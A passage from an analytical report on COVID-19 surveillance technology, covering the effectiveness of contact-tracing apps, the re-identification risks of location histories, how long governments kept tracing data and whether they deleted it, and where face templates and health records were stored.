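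The comparison may overstate the app's effect, because areas with many users may have been more careful in other ways. The model depends on assumptions about how people behaved after a warning. But the estimated effect was substantial even at the low end of both ranges. Kendall and colleagues (2023) later estimated that the app's warnings prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year.

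Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2023) then analysed 7 million contacts whom the app had warned. The chance of a reported infection at first rose by about 1.1% for each hour of exposure, and it kept rising with longer contact. Bluetooth data could therefore separate riskier contacts from safer ones, which a connection to the same phone mast can't do.

The app's 6% is a little higher than the 3.5% to 4.8% for Israeli phone tracking. The two aren't strictly comparable, since testing and infection rates differed, but the English result shows that a tracing system can do about as well without recording where anyone has been. (The app also had a separate venue check-in, which played no part in the Bluetooth warnings.)

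The usual objection to such apps is low uptake. If 28% of people use an app and mix at random, both people have it in only about 8% of contacts (0.28²). The real figure was probably higher, because users tend to live and work among other users.

*Evaluating How Smartphone Contact Tracing Technology Can Reduce the Spread*, a modelling study, concluded that an app would need more than 80% uptake to work on its own in a first outbreak. The English app helped with far lower uptake, but it operated alongside lockdowns and human tracers. In the same model, better precision mainly reduced the number of people in quarantine and had little effect on the number infected. If that is right, Israel's coarse data mostly restricted people's freedom of movement and made little difference to the epidemic.

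Israel's voluntary app did badly. In August 2020 it had about 900,000 users in a country with 5.6 million smartphones, and in one week more people removed it than downloaded it. About 500,000 "kosher" phones, which many ultra-Orthodox Israelis use, couldn't run apps. Phone-mast tracking reached those phones too, an advantage over Bluetooth.

Brookings (2020) points out that Bluetooth data are hard to collect in bulk, so health officials can't get a full picture of who has been exposed or decide who must quarantine.

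### Why location histories are hard to make anonymous

A location history without a name still shows a pattern that few other people share. Stanley and Granick cite US research which found that 5% of people can be singled out by the census tracts where they live and work, areas about the size of a postal district. At least half can be singled out by their home and work census blocks, which in a city are about the size of a street block.

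*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) tested how few location points single out one person, using 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. The records gave the nearest mast and the hour. The researchers picked a few points at random from one person's records, such as "near this mast between 8 and 9 on Tuesday", and counted how many people's records contained all of them. Four points singled out 95% of people, and two singled out more than half.

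Making the data ten times coarser reduces the number of people who can be singled out by only about 21%, because that number falls roughly with the tenth root of the resolution.

One objection was that people would be harder to pick out in a larger population. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested this with three months of data and a model of how uniqueness changes with population size. They estimated that four location points would still single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. Their guaranteed minimum was 22% with four points and 87% with five.

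A person's location history can be unique in a dataset without revealing who they are, because an outsider must already know a few of their places and times to recognise it. A colleague, a former partner or a social media follower could easily know four such points. The security service or a health agency doesn't need that knowledge, because its records already include a name or phone number.

Combining many people's location records is safer for privacy. Google published the percentage change in visits to types of places, without individual traces. Panduranga and colleagues describe how officials could use this data to judge whether people were staying at home. These figures can't be used to identify anyone's contacts.

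### What published routes did to Korean patients

South Korean authorities published patients' routes, without their names, so that strangers who had been in the same places could come forward for a test. *Too Much Information* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined the routes of 970 patients from seven large cities between January and April 2020. Every route gave the patient's sex, and most gave an exact age. More than 70% disclosed something about where the patient lived or worked, and 48.7% disclosed a relationship with another person.

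Jung and colleagues also showed how to estimate where a patient lived when the authorities had left out the address. If a log records that a patient walked home from a named shop in four minutes, and people walk at about 3 kilometres an hour, the home is within 200 metres of the shop. In the city from the earlier example, about 630 people live within that distance. If the log also lists the patient as a 50-year-old woman, only about four of them are likely to match, and a neighbour could probably guess which one is the patient.

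Details published about COVID-19 cases led to speculation and abuse. *South Korea's Tracking Of COVID-19 Patients Raises Privacy Concerns* (Kuhn, 2020) reports that patient 15 shared a meal with his sister-in-law, who caught the virus, and that social media users speculated about an affair. The Jakarta Post's *Too much information* (2020) reports that two patients were accused of an affair because their logs looked alike. A woman who worked for Samsung received hateful comments after a mayor revealed that her boyfriend belonged to Shincheonji. *Coronavirus privacy* (Kim) quotes an alert that gave a 43-year-old man's home district and said he had caught the virus from the instructor of a sexual harassment class.

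After the Itaewon outbreak, the media reported that the clubs were gay venues. Many gay men in South Korea hide their sexuality for fear of discrimination, so the city worried that they would avoid testing. The city consulted gay and lesbian groups and offered tests that required only a phone number. Kang and colleagues count 1,627 anonymous tests by 25 May, of which one was positive.

This harmed public health as well as the patients, because contact tracing depends on people taking tests. Privacy International's *South Korean public tracking leads to personal harassment* cites a survey in which people feared being criticised after an infection more than the infection itself.

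Jeong reported in *Human Rights Commissioner* that on 9 March 2020 Choi Young-ae, chair of the National Human Rights Commission, objected that local authorities were revealing more about patients than they needed to. Five days later the government told authorities to leave out detailed home addresses and other identifying details. Jung and colleagues found that this improved only some kinds of disclosure, such as those about workplaces and routines. Listing places and times without linking them to a patient would have warned strangers equally well.

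### The case for location data, and its critics

Supporters of location data argue that human tracing is slow and depends on what patients remember. *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that identifying a patient's contacts, 36 on average, takes about 12 hours of work. Tracers in Israel were supposed to start two hours after a positive result but took 5 to 12 hours, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Epidemiological Investigations to Break the Covid-19 Infection Chains* (2021). They were also supposed to find at least ten contacts per patient, but did so in 5% of investigations in October 2020 and at most 20% that winter. About 4,500 patients refused to cooperate. Patients also forget strangers or never knew their names.

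Stanley and Granick accept using a patient's own location records, and suggest going through them with the patient to help them remember. They oppose matching a patient's trace against everyone else's, because the data are too imprecise and can't distinguish a bank teller behind a screen from a dinner companion. The Israeli auditors, who had no objection in principle, also recommended combining phone data with interviews. South Korea normally did something similar, but patients had no choice.

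Panduranga and colleagues noted that one in five American adults had no smartphone and would be left out, and that many of them were old or poor. They also wrote that under American law a phone company could not hand over an individual's location without a warrant, but the government might buy similar data from a broker who had obtained them from an app developer. Few rules stopped agencies from then sharing the data with each other.

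Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that emergency surveillance often outlasts its justification. Israel's Supreme Court ordered an end to the phone tracking in March 2021 (Michigan Public, 2021). When the government wanted to bring it back later that year, the comptroller, Matanyahu Englman, objected, again citing his 3.5% figure, according to Ynet News' *Comptroller says Shin Bet phone tracking 'not efficient'*.

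## How long were the data kept, and were they deleted?

Contact tracers have little use for a location record after about three weeks, and a temperature reading is useless once a guard has decided whether to let somebody in. But operators set retention periods ranging from 14 days to 20 years. When the emergencies ended, Australia and Singapore deleted their central tracing records, as their laws required, and Australia's privacy regulator checked the result. India and the Chinese city of Wuxi also announced deletions, but there is less proof that they happened. Stated retention periods in England and Hong Kong still allowed officials to hold some patients' records in 2026.

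### Deriving a period from its purpose

When a patient tests positive, tracers may want to know where the patient caught the virus. Symptoms can take up to 14 days to appear after infection. If getting a test and a result then takes up to a week, tracers need records going back 14 to 21 days. A typical case would need only about eight days of records, because symptoms appear after four or five days on average and the test takes about three.

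Tracers also want to warn people whom the patient may have infected, but a warning is useful only while the contact could still infect somebody else. A contact who falls ill 14 days after the meeting and stays infectious for seven days can pass the virus on until day 21. Britain's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) used these two periods to set a 21-day limit on the venue check-ins that its app stored on people's phones, according to its *NHS COVID-19 app privacy notice* (2020). DHSC needed the codes that linked a test result to an app only to deliver the result, so it deleted them within 24 to 48 hours.

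A temperature reading used to decide entry does not need to be stored. To check how well the camera works, an operator can count the people who passed, the alarms and the confirmed fevers without recording anyone's identity. Takayama's team needed only those totals to assess the camera at Naha airport. Hawaii's 30-minute limit on keeping pictures gave staff time to find a feverish passenger. A record of whether someone stayed at home is useful until the quarantine ends or, if that person faces a fine, until the deadline for contesting it has passed.

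The retention period greatly affects how much data an operator holds. Suppose a venue has 100,000 visitors a day and stores one record per visit. With a 14-day limit, it holds 1.4 million records at any time. After five years without deletion, it holds about 180 million, and more than 99% of them are too old for tracing. A theft of the database would then expose about 130 times as many visits.

Someone who scans in at three places a day generates 42 records in 14 days and about 5,500 in five years. Even 42 is far more than de Montjoye and colleagues needed to single out most people in phone records. A short retention period therefore limits how much of a person's life the records reveal, but it doesn't prevent the person from being identified.

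### The periods that operators set

| System | On the person's phone | With the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google's exposure notification | 14 days | Codes that infected users agreed to share |
| TraceTogether, Singapore | 25 days | Until the government stood the system down |
| COVIDSafe, Australia | 21 days | Until the minister ended the scheme |
| Aarogya Setu, India | 30 days | 45 days, or 60 days after a patient's recovery, under a general ceiling of 180 days |
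| LeaveHomeSafe, Hong Kong | 31 days | Seven years for visits that confirmed patients submitted |
| Home Quarantine, Poland | No stated period | Selfies until the account closed, other data for six years |
| Test and Trace, England | 21 days for check-ins in the app | 21 days for venues' customer logs, up to eight years for some infection-control records |
| Brussels Airport's health questionnaires | None | Five years |

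The software that Apple and Google built into phones for national Bluetooth apps had the shortest retention period. Google and Apple's *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) said that the data would stay on the phone but gave no number of days. Google's *Overview of COVID-19 Exposure Notification* says that an infected user's phone uploads its random codes from the last 14 days if the user consents. California used the system, and its Department of Public Health told users that their phones permanently erased the codes after 14 days, or once an alert had gone out.

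Phones kept records for 25 days in Singapore, according to Smart Nation Singapore, and for 31 days in Hong Kong, both a little longer than tracing requires. Each day the phone deleted its oldest records, so deletion didn't depend on an official deciding that the pandemic was over.

India had two sets of limits. *The Aarogya Setu Data Access and Knowledge Sharing Protocol, 2020* (Government of India, 2020) set the 180-day maximum for keeping contact, location and self-assessment data, about nine times as long as tracing needs. The shorter limits in the table come from the app's privacy policy, as quoted in MediaNama's *Aarogya Setu app data access sharing protocol discontinued* (2022).

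Sharing could extend the maximum retention period. An agency that received the data could normally keep them for 180 days from the day it accessed them, and so could any third party it passed them to. Data shared on the last allowed day each time could therefore be kept for 540 days under the protocol.

The longest retention periods came from general record-keeping rules. In Poland, accounts on the Home Quarantine app lasted 14 days. Under the app's terms of use, *Regulamin aplikacji „Kwarantanna domowa”*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs then kept each user's name, phone number, address and recorded locations for six years, the general time limit for civil claims. The government's voluntary Bluetooth app, ProteGO Safe, kept records of encounters on the phone for at most 14 days, according to its privacy policy, *Polityka prywatności*.

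England initially planned to keep data for even longer. When Test and Trace, the national testing and contact tracing service, started in May 2020, Public Health England planned to keep identifiable data on patients and people with symptoms for 20 years, and on their contacts for five. The agency said it might need the data to control the virus "both currently and possibly in the future", according to Computer Weekly. ITPro's *The NHS has yet to assess the risks* reported that the agency announced these periods before finishing its data protection impact assessment, the study of risks that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

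By December 2021 the maximum retention period had fallen to eight years, according to DHSC's *Test and Trace* (2021). The figure probably comes from the health service's records management code, which DHSC's *Test and Trace Support Payment scheme privacy notice* cites for the same eight-year period.

The few passengers at Brussels Airport whom thermal cameras flagged at 38°C or above went to a second check and answered a questionnaire about their symptoms and other aspects of their health. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Temperature checks at Brussels Airport (Belgium)* (2022), gives a storage period of five years. The decision to let a passenger fly took minutes, so it can't explain keeping the answers that long. The operators had made no impact assessment for this storage, one of several failings that led the Belgian regulator to fine them.

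### Deletion by law in Australia and Singapore

Australia's parliament wrote the privacy rules for the COVIDSafe app into the Privacy Act in May 2020. Once the health minister declared the scheme over, the health department had to stop collecting data and delete everything in the central store as soon as reasonably practicable. It then had to tell the minister, the privacy regulator and the users that it had done so. The declaration took effect on 16 August 2022. The department deleted the store and all its back-ups on 30 September, 45 days later.

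The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), reported on the deletion in *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* (2022). Its staff examined the department's evidence and interviewed officials, with help from the accounting firm PwC. They concluded that the department had deleted users' registration details, their encrypted identifiers and the records of which phones had been near each other. The department kept aggregated statistics because Australia's Archives Act forbids officials from destroying government records unless another law requires it.

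The regulator found that the department had committed one breach by not doing enough to tell users that it could no longer collect their data. The department had put a message in the final version of the app, but it could not message users after deleting the data it needed to reach them.

The OAIC's *COVIDSafe Assessment 4* found that, while COVIDSafe was running, the department had no measures to prevent the use or disclosure of a user's registration data when it could not delete the data immediately on request. The OAIC rated this a high privacy risk.

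The law also left the end date to the minister. Between 16 November 2021 and 15 May 2022, no user who tested positive uploaded any data, yet the scheme ran for another three months. The privacy commissioner, Angelene Falk, still thought the law had worked, and called legislation "the strongest form of protection" in remarks the OAIC published when it finished its oversight. The evidence mostly supports her, since the department had a duty to delete the data and the regulator had a legal standard to check it against.

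Singapore passed a similar law in February 2021. It let a minister set a date after which the country would no longer need its tracing systems, TraceTogether, which recorded encounters, and SafeEntry, which recorded venue check-ins. The administrator then had to stop collecting data and delete what it held.

The government stopped using the systems long before it set that date. The health ministry ended all uploads of TraceTogether's Bluetooth data on 26 April 2022 (Singapore Ministry of Health, *TraceTogether Data*, 2023). By February 2023 it had deleted identifiable tracing data from its databases but kept registration details, such as names and contact numbers. The health minister said this was so that people would not have to register again if a dangerous variant appeared (Ong, *Opening Remarks by Minister for Health Mr Ong Ye Kung*, 2023).

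The date came on 5 January 2024, more than 20 months after the last upload. By 1 February, the government had also deleted the registration details and dismantled the servers, according to *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024) by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. The police kept one set of TraceTogether data, from a May 2020 murder case, and will hold it indefinitely because the conviction could be challenged in court many years later.

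No outside body seems to have checked whether Singapore deleted its contact tracing data. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) praised the government for following through, but questioned how anyone could know the data were gone and suggested an audit.

### India's sunset clause

India's protocol had a sunset clause, under which it would expire after six months unless a government committee extended it because the pandemic was continuing. The committee extended it to May 2021 and then to May 2022, after which it lapsed.

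The clause ended the protocol and its safeguards, including the 180-day ceiling and the limits on sharing, but left the app running. Only demographic data, such as names, phone numbers and travel history, had a retention period tied to how long the protocol was in force. For everything else, users had to rely on the app's privacy policy. In Australia and Singapore, the end date instead created a duty to delete the data.

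The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, also objected that the clause did not mention destroying the servers and systems built for the app. In 2022 it used freedom-of-information requests to ask whether officials had deleted the data collected up to 10 May that year. MediaNama reports that the reply only cited the privacy policy, although an official told the Economic Times that the government had purged the data.

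Later answers in parliament gave two different dates. According to a Parliament of India document, the government ended the contact tracing feature and deleted its data with effect from 1 April 2021. But The Free Press Journal's *Aarogya Setu contact-tracing data gone, informs Govt* reports that minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar told the lower house the government had deleted data collected up to 10 May 2022. Both could be true if the earlier date applies to the Bluetooth encounters and the later one to everything else in the app.

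The deletion is hard to confirm because the protocol's controls were weak in practice. The Quint's *Govt fails to implement its own data protection safeguards* reported that officials had set up neither audits nor a procedure for anonymising the data. In one reply, officials provided no list of the research institutions that had received data, and in the next they denied sharing any under the protocol. In May 2022 the app had about 216 million registered users, who had to rely on the government's statement that the data had been deleted.

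### What Chinese cities did with health-code data

China abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, leaving almost three years of records in local government databases. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Messy Afterlife of China's Covid Data* (2023) reported that the central government let local officials decide what to do with them. In February 2023, Guangdong became the first province to announce that it would delete the data from its health-code app. Cai's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code* reported that some other regions planned to keep theirs for digital government projects. Shanghai turned its health code into a permanent city code.

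Wuxi, a city of about 7.5 million people in Jiangsu province, went furthest in deleting its data. At the start of March 2023, its big data centre announced that it had deleted one billion pieces of personal information, mainly from testing and from tracking people's movements. Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data* reports that the city also shut down 40 apps. Officials invited outside auditors and notaries to witness the process and confirm that nobody could restore the data. CNN could not independently verify the deletion.

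A billion records is about 130 per resident. A resident who scanned in once a day would have generated more than that in five months, not counting test results. The deletion may therefore have covered only part of what the city collected, and Cang (2023), in China Daily, calls it the "first batch".

Yan Chunshui, deputy director of the city's big data administration, argued that deleting data was one of the best ways to prevent leaks and also freed up storage. It had emerged in July 2022 that a database apparently covering up to a billion Chinese citizens had been open on the internet for more than a year.

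Officials elsewhere may have had an incentive to keep the data. A person close to one provincial capital's data system told the South China Morning Post that the pandemic data were more comprehensive than earlier records and would probably end up in a police database. This is one anonymous source describing one city, but if local officials were free to choose, nothing in the national policy would have prevented such a transfer.

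### Face images and templates

Operators published much less about what happened to face data. Wuxi's announcement covered testing and movement records but gave no separate figure for face images or templates. Ruili and Beijing's Shijingshan district, whose gates relied on databases of residents' faces, do not appear to have announced deleting them. Moscow does not appear to have said what happened to the photographs on its quarantine watch list. A 2025 Chinese rule limits storage of face data to the shortest time the purpose requires.

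Poland's selfies are the clearest case of early deletion. The ministry's terms provided for deleting them when it deactivated the account, normally after 14 days, but for keeping the location data for six years. A stored photograph of a face can be matched against images from other cameras, so the ministry was right to delete the photographs first. But the remaining data still showed where a named person had been and when.

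The four-second limit at Tokyo's Olympic gates applied only to the template made at the checkpoint, so it does not establish when the registered templates on the server were deleted.

Deleting a photograph does not remove a person's biometric data if the operator keeps the face template made from it. The Polish terms list seven possible recipients of the app's data, including the police, provincial governors and private software firms. Deleting the data from the ministry's server would not delete any copies these recipients held. An auditor would therefore have to check for images, templates, back-ups and copies that other organisations received.

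### The case for keeping records longer

Researchers and auditors often need names to be kept for a while. Shaum and colleagues could find the infected travellers whom American airports had missed only because they had names to match against Colorado's register. Israel's auditors needed to know which of the people flagged by phone location data later tested positive. If officials had deleted everything after 21 days, nobody could have measured how badly the airport checks performed.

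However, these jobs end once somebody has linked the lists. The operator can then keep the totals and delete the names, much as Australia kept its statistics. If the operator removes only the names, the remaining routes can still identify people. Zhao Hong, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, also argued for full deletion, saying that masking personal details cannot remove the risk of exposure. Zhao said operators who want to use the data for something else should ask people's permission again.

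Some studies need individual records, for example to follow patients' health over many years. For these, an operator can move a reduced copy to a separate archive, where researchers can apply for access and the police and the original operator have none. This works only if the archive is built before the deletion date. India's protocol provided for part of this arrangement by having an expert committee approve universities' requests for anonymised data, but according to The Quint, the anonymisation procedure did not exist.

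Public Health England's argument about future outbreaks is somewhat persuasive for patients, whose infections belong in their medical history. It is much weaker for contacts, because a list of the people somebody met in 2020 will not help tracers find anyone in a later outbreak. England's first plan would have kept contacts' details for five years.

The argument from legal claims was examined most fully in Poland. A man who had used the quarantine app from 2 to 19 December 2020 asked the ministry to delete his data on the day his quarantine ended. The ministry refused, and the data protection authority ordered the deletion in September 2021. The ministry lost in a Warsaw court in 2022 and appealed to Poland's Supreme Administrative Court, whose judgment, *III OSK 32/23* (2025), sets out both sides' arguments.

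The ministry argued that it could not know in advance who would sue or over what. A user could have his data erased and then sue over how the ministry had handled them, leaving it without evidence for its defence. It added that the man's complaint to the regulator showed a lawsuit was a real possibility.

The court rejected this on 12 December 2025. The GDPR allows an organisation to process even sensitive data when it needs them for legal claims, but the judges held that this does not cover storing data "just in case" someone might make a claim. The man had made no claim, and the law that made the app compulsory applied only to people still in quarantine. The ruling concerns one user's data, but its reasoning would apply to anyone who finished quarantine without a dispute.

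The ministry's worry about evidence was reasonable, but keeping everyone's locations for six years was a crude solution. The ministry could have kept the records of people who had been fined or had filed a claim, as Singapore's police kept data from one murder case, and deleted the rest. A fined user might want his location record kept to prove that he had been at home.

The ministry wanted to keep this user's data for six years, from 20 December 2020 to December 2026. In January 2023 the court suspended the deletion order while it considered the appeal, so by the time of the judgment the ministry had been able to hold the data for almost five of the six years.

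## What does on-device storage protect, and what does it leave exposed?

On-device storage mainly protects people against bulk access. When a million location histories are stored on a million phones, nobody can search them all with one order or steal them all in one break-in. On-device storage does much less for a person already singled out, because police can seize the phone and a guard can insist on seeing it. The Polish ministry could retain one man's quarantine record only because the ministry, rather than his phone, stored it.

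Storing face templates on the operator's machine at the door gives weaker protection. A central agency may be unable to reach a template there, but the person it describes has no more control over it than over a record on a server.

### One visit under four designs

When a machine at a market entrance reads a visitor's temperature and checks her face, the system's design determines what happens to the data.

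A read-and-discard machine keeps the image in working memory while it calculates, shows the guard a result, and overwrites the image with the next one. Once that happens, there is nothing left to copy, demand or leak. But the person being screened has to trust the software, because a machine that saves images looks the same from the outside, and a later update could switch saving on. If the guard turns them away, they also have no record they can use to contest the reading.

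If the machine stores a record of the woman's visit, the market's manager can read it, and so can the installer if he kept the administrator's password. Police or health officials can ask the manager for the record without her finding out.

If a shopper's phone stores the record of her market visit and the market keeps nothing, an official who wants the record has to go to her. Other people may still get it through an app with too many permissions, an unencrypted backup, or a passcode that her husband knows.

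With a central server, the screening machine sends a visitor's identity, the place and the time to an agency that collects the same data from every other entrance. The agency's staff and contractors can then see where the visitor has been all week, and so can anyone who obtains a court order or breaks into the server.

| Design | Who can read or copy the record | Whom an official must ask | What one leak exposes |
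|---|---|---|---|
| Read and discard | The guard, while the result is on the screen | Nobody has it | The person at the gate at that moment |
| Operator's checkpoint machine | The operator and its installer | The operator | Everyone on file at that door |
| Person's own phone | The owner, and any app or person with access to the phone | The owner | One person |
| Central server | The agency and its contractors | The agency | Everyone in the system |

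Storing face templates on each gate limits how many a thief can take from one machine, but it creates more machines to protect and more copies to delete. Suppose a district has 294 housing compounds with face gates, as Beijing's Shijingshan did, and each compound has 3,000 residents and four gates. A central server would hold 882,000 templates. If each gate holds only its own compound's templates, a thief who opens one machine gets 3,000. But the district then has to protect 1,176 machines at street level, containing about 3.5 million copies, and when a resident moves out, someone has to delete their template from four machines.

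### Storing and processing are separate choices

Processing data means computing something from it, such as a temperature or a face match, while storing data means keeping it afterwards. A seller can truthfully advertise on-device processing for a camera that calculates a person's temperature itself and then uploads the reading with their name.

Storage and comparison can happen in different places. The Tokyo Olympic gates compared faces at the checkpoint, but the organisers kept the registered templates on a server. An airport can instead store the template on the passenger's phone and run the comparison on its own machine. The airport then has the template during the comparison, so the passenger relies on its promise to delete it. The raw record stays on the owner's phone only if the phone handles both storage and comparison.

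### Matching on the phone

The system that Apple and Google built for national Bluetooth apps came closest to that. Each phone generated a random key every day and used it to compute 144 identifiers, one for every ten minutes. It broadcast the current identifier over Bluetooth, and nearby phones recorded it with the time and signal strength.

When a user tested positive and agreed to warn others, the phone uploaded its daily keys from the last 14 days. The health authority published the keys, and every other phone downloaded them, recomputed the identifiers and looked for them in its own list. If a phone found enough matches with a strong enough signal, it displayed a warning.

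Sending keys instead of identifiers also kept the download small. For 1,000 newly infected users, a phone downloaded up to 14,000 keys of 16 bytes each, or about 224 kilobytes, and computed about 2 million identifiers from them.

In Apple and Google's system, the server received keys from infected users but no list of the people they had met. In Australia's COVIDSafe, an infected user uploaded the encounters themselves, so the central store held data about contacts who had uploaded nothing. Human tracers could then call those contacts, which Apple and Google's design did not allow.

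The published keys could expose some of an infected user's movements. A daily key links all 144 of that day's identifiers, so someone with hidden Bluetooth receivers at ten shop doors could work out that the same infected user's phone had passed three of them in one morning. A camera at one of the doors could also record the user's face. The trail normally ended at midnight, because the phone generated each day's key independently. A user who had met only one person all week would know from a warning who was infected, wherever the data were stored.

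Israel's HaMagen app, which the health ministry launched in March 2020, the same month the security service began its phone tracking, matched places instead of encounters between phones. It stored the phone's location history on the phone. The ministry published the places and times of confirmed patients' visits, and the app regularly downloaded this list and compared it with the stored history. If a patient had been in a pharmacy from 17:00 to 17:20 and the phone had been there at 17:10, the app showed the user the place and time, and the user could decide whether to tell the ministry.

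So the phone ran the same comparison that the security service was running centrally, but the user could see why the app had flagged them. That would have helped the woman who had to quarantine after waving from the street. The ministry learned that users had been flagged only if they reported it, so it could not enforce quarantine on those who did not.

HaMagen protected healthy users' privacy better than patients'. Anyone could read the published list of places patients had been, and somebody who knew a patient's habits might recognise them from it, as neighbours did in South Korea. Apple and Google's system published random numbers without locations, which made recognising patients much harder. But it could not tell users where they had met an infected person, or warn somebody who entered a room after the patient had left.

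### Cameras that keep no picture, and sensors that can't take one

A fever camera can work without sending images anywhere. Finding a face, reading its hottest point and comparing the reading with a threshold take little computing power, so a small computer beside the camera can do all three. Thailand's µTherm-FaceSense worked without a database.

Discarding the picture is not enough if the operator writes down what was in it, as Heathrow did in its trial.

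A stricter option is to use a sensor too coarse to show a face. Some cheap infrared sensors produce images of only 8 by 8 pixels. With a 60-degree field of view, such a sensor covers a width of about 2.3 metres at a distance of 2 metres, so each pixel spans about 29 centimetres of the scene. A face 15 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high fills only about 36% of a pixel, which is too little detail for any software to recognise someone.

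The sensor could not detect a fever either. If a face at 35°C fills about 36% of a pixel and a wall at 22°C fills the rest, the pixel reads about 26.7°C. A fever that warms the skin by 1.5°C raises that reading by about 0.5°C. But if a healthy person steps 10 centimetres closer, their face fills about 40% of the pixel, which causes about the same rise. The sensor can count people in a room without identifying them, but fever screening at that distance needs a far more detailed image.

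The privacy risk comes from measuring temperature at a distance. A handheld thermometer can read a single spot without taking a picture because the operator holds it a few centimetres from the forehead. It can't collect faces, though it misses many fevers. A camera that discards each image after reading the temperature detects more fevers, but its privacy depends on how it is configured.

### Europe's answer for airports: who holds the key

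In February 2024 the French data protection authority asked its European counterparts whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to move passengers faster through security, bag drop, boarding and lounges. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition*, adopted in response on 23 May 2024, compares four ways of storing the face template that passengers register in advance.

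| Where the template is stored | Who can unlock it | Comparison | Storage period | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the passenger, on a phone or on paper | The airport, when the passenger presents it | One-to-one | For example, until the passport expires | Acceptable in principle |
| In a database at the airport | Nobody without the passenger's key | One-to-one | For example, up to a year after the last flight | Acceptable in principle, if the operator can justify the period |
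| In a database at the airport | The airport | One-to-many | Typically 48 hours | Not acceptable |
| In the cloud | The airline or its provider | One-to-many | As long as the customer has an account | Not acceptable |

When the passenger's phone stores the face template, the airport registers the face once and keeps no copy. The phone displays the template and identity details as a QR code that only the airport's key can decrypt. A machine at the checkpoint scans the code, photographs the passenger, compares the photo's template with the one in the code and deletes the data. A stranger who photographs the code can't read it, and the airport has no template to decrypt until the passenger arrives.

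When the airport stores the face template encrypted with the passenger's key, the QR code carries that key instead of the template. The checkpoint machine fetches the encrypted template from the database and decrypts it for that one comparison. The airport adds a second layer of encryption with its own key. Someone who copied the database would still need each passenger's key to read the templates.

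The Board accepted a database that might last for years and rejected one that the airport would empty after about two days, so its main concern was who controls the data. If the airport holds the keys, one breach can expose every passenger on file, and whoever has the templates can use them to identify the same people elsewhere. A short retention period reduces the number of people on file but doesn't protect those who are on file when a breach happens.

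The two rejected designs also search for a passenger among many, while the two accepted ones check a claimed identity. The opinion therefore doesn't show how the Board would judge an airport that held the keys but made only one-to-one comparisons. Giving passengers the keys also rules out face identification, because a machine can't search a crowd's templates for a match if it needs a separate key from each person to unlock them.

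The Board accepts this in principle if, among other conditions, the operator shows that no less intrusive method would work as well. It would not allow a face check where nobody currently checks passengers' identity documents, since the check would collect data that the airport had managed without. The safeguards include disconnecting the checkpoint machines from the network while they operate, starting the camera only after the passenger does something, and keeping bystanders out of the picture. Passengers who refuse must have another way through, without penalties such as much longer waits.

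The Board listed comparing faces on the phone as an option, not a requirement, but warned that it might involve outside service providers and spread the template further than comparing them on a machine at the airport would. Keeping a computation on the phone is therefore not always more private.

The opinion covers only passenger flow, not border control or any other purpose, and the Board left open whether passengers' consent would be valid. A health authority would have a more important aim than shorter queues, and so a stronger case for intruding on privacy. But the Board rejected the operator-controlled databases partly because other designs could achieve a similar result, and that reasoning also applies to a health gate that checks whether a code belongs to the person presenting it. The gate could compare the person's face with a template stored in the code.

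A code on a phone would not have suited Shijingshan's gates, which let residents through without a phone. But the European Data Protection Board noted that passengers could also carry the template printed on paper, which would avoid both the phone and a database of the whole district. People can lose the paper, though, and have to guard it as carefully as a key.

### China's default: the face stays in the machine

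Since 1 June 2025, China has required operators to store facial information inside the face recognition device and barred them from sending it out over the internet. It had no such rule during the pandemic. Both requirements are in Article 8 of the *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security.

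The rule does not apply when a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise, or when the person gives separate consent. The government could therefore suspend it in an epidemic by adopting a regulation. The consent exception matters most at gates where people have little choice, though Article 10 helps there. If another method serves the same purpose, face recognition cannot be the only option, and anyone who refuses it must be offered a reasonable and convenient alternative. National regulations can override that requirement too.

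The European opinion and the Chinese measures both favour storage on a device, but not on the same device. The Chinese default leaves the template with whoever runs the gate. That protects residents against a single huge leak and against an operator who casually uploads faces to a vendor's cloud, but not against the operator itself or an official who visits the compound and asks for the device.

Article 8 covers facial information, meaning biometric data about a person's features. A message that a named resident passed gate 3 at 08:14 contains no such data, so a machine could apparently keep every template on the device and still report every visit. The ban on transmission refers to the internet, and the measures do not specify whether a closed government network counts. The measures also exclude research and the training of algorithms.

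Article 11 is in tension with Article 8. It encourages operators to verify people's identities through national channels, such as the state's population database and its online identity service, so that they collect and store fewer faces themselves. A housing company that does this holds less data that could leak, but every check then passes through a state system, which could record who was checked and when.

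Two other provisions would have affected pandemic gates. Anyone who stores the facial information of 100,000 people must file details with the provincial internet regulator within 30 working days, including the purpose, the security measures and an impact assessment. A database of Ruili's 267,000 residents would have passed that threshold, but a housing compound with its own machines would not. Article 13 allows face recognition equipment in public places only where it is necessary for public security. The measures do not mention epidemics, so a city would have to argue that infection control qualifies.

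### What a query reveals

A gate that stores nothing can still create a central record on the server it queries. Even if a Shanghai digital sentinel had deleted everything a second after each check, the server would have received an identity, a place and a time. A few months of such queries would show a person's home, workplace and routine without any photographs.

Engineers could avoid the query by having the machine at each gate download a list of everyone with a red code and check it locally, so that the server would not learn who had come in. But every market and office block would then have a list of infected and quarantined people. Replacing the names with scrambled identifiers would help only if nobody could make the machine test names one after another until it found a match.

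A better method is to let people carry digitally signed proof of their health status. The European Union's Digital COVID Certificate, introduced in 2021, was a QR code containing a person's vaccination, test or recovery details and the issuing authority's digital signature. The checker's app held the authorities' public keys, which can confirm a signature but can't produce one. The app checked the signature without contacting the authority, so the authority did not find out where the holder had gone.

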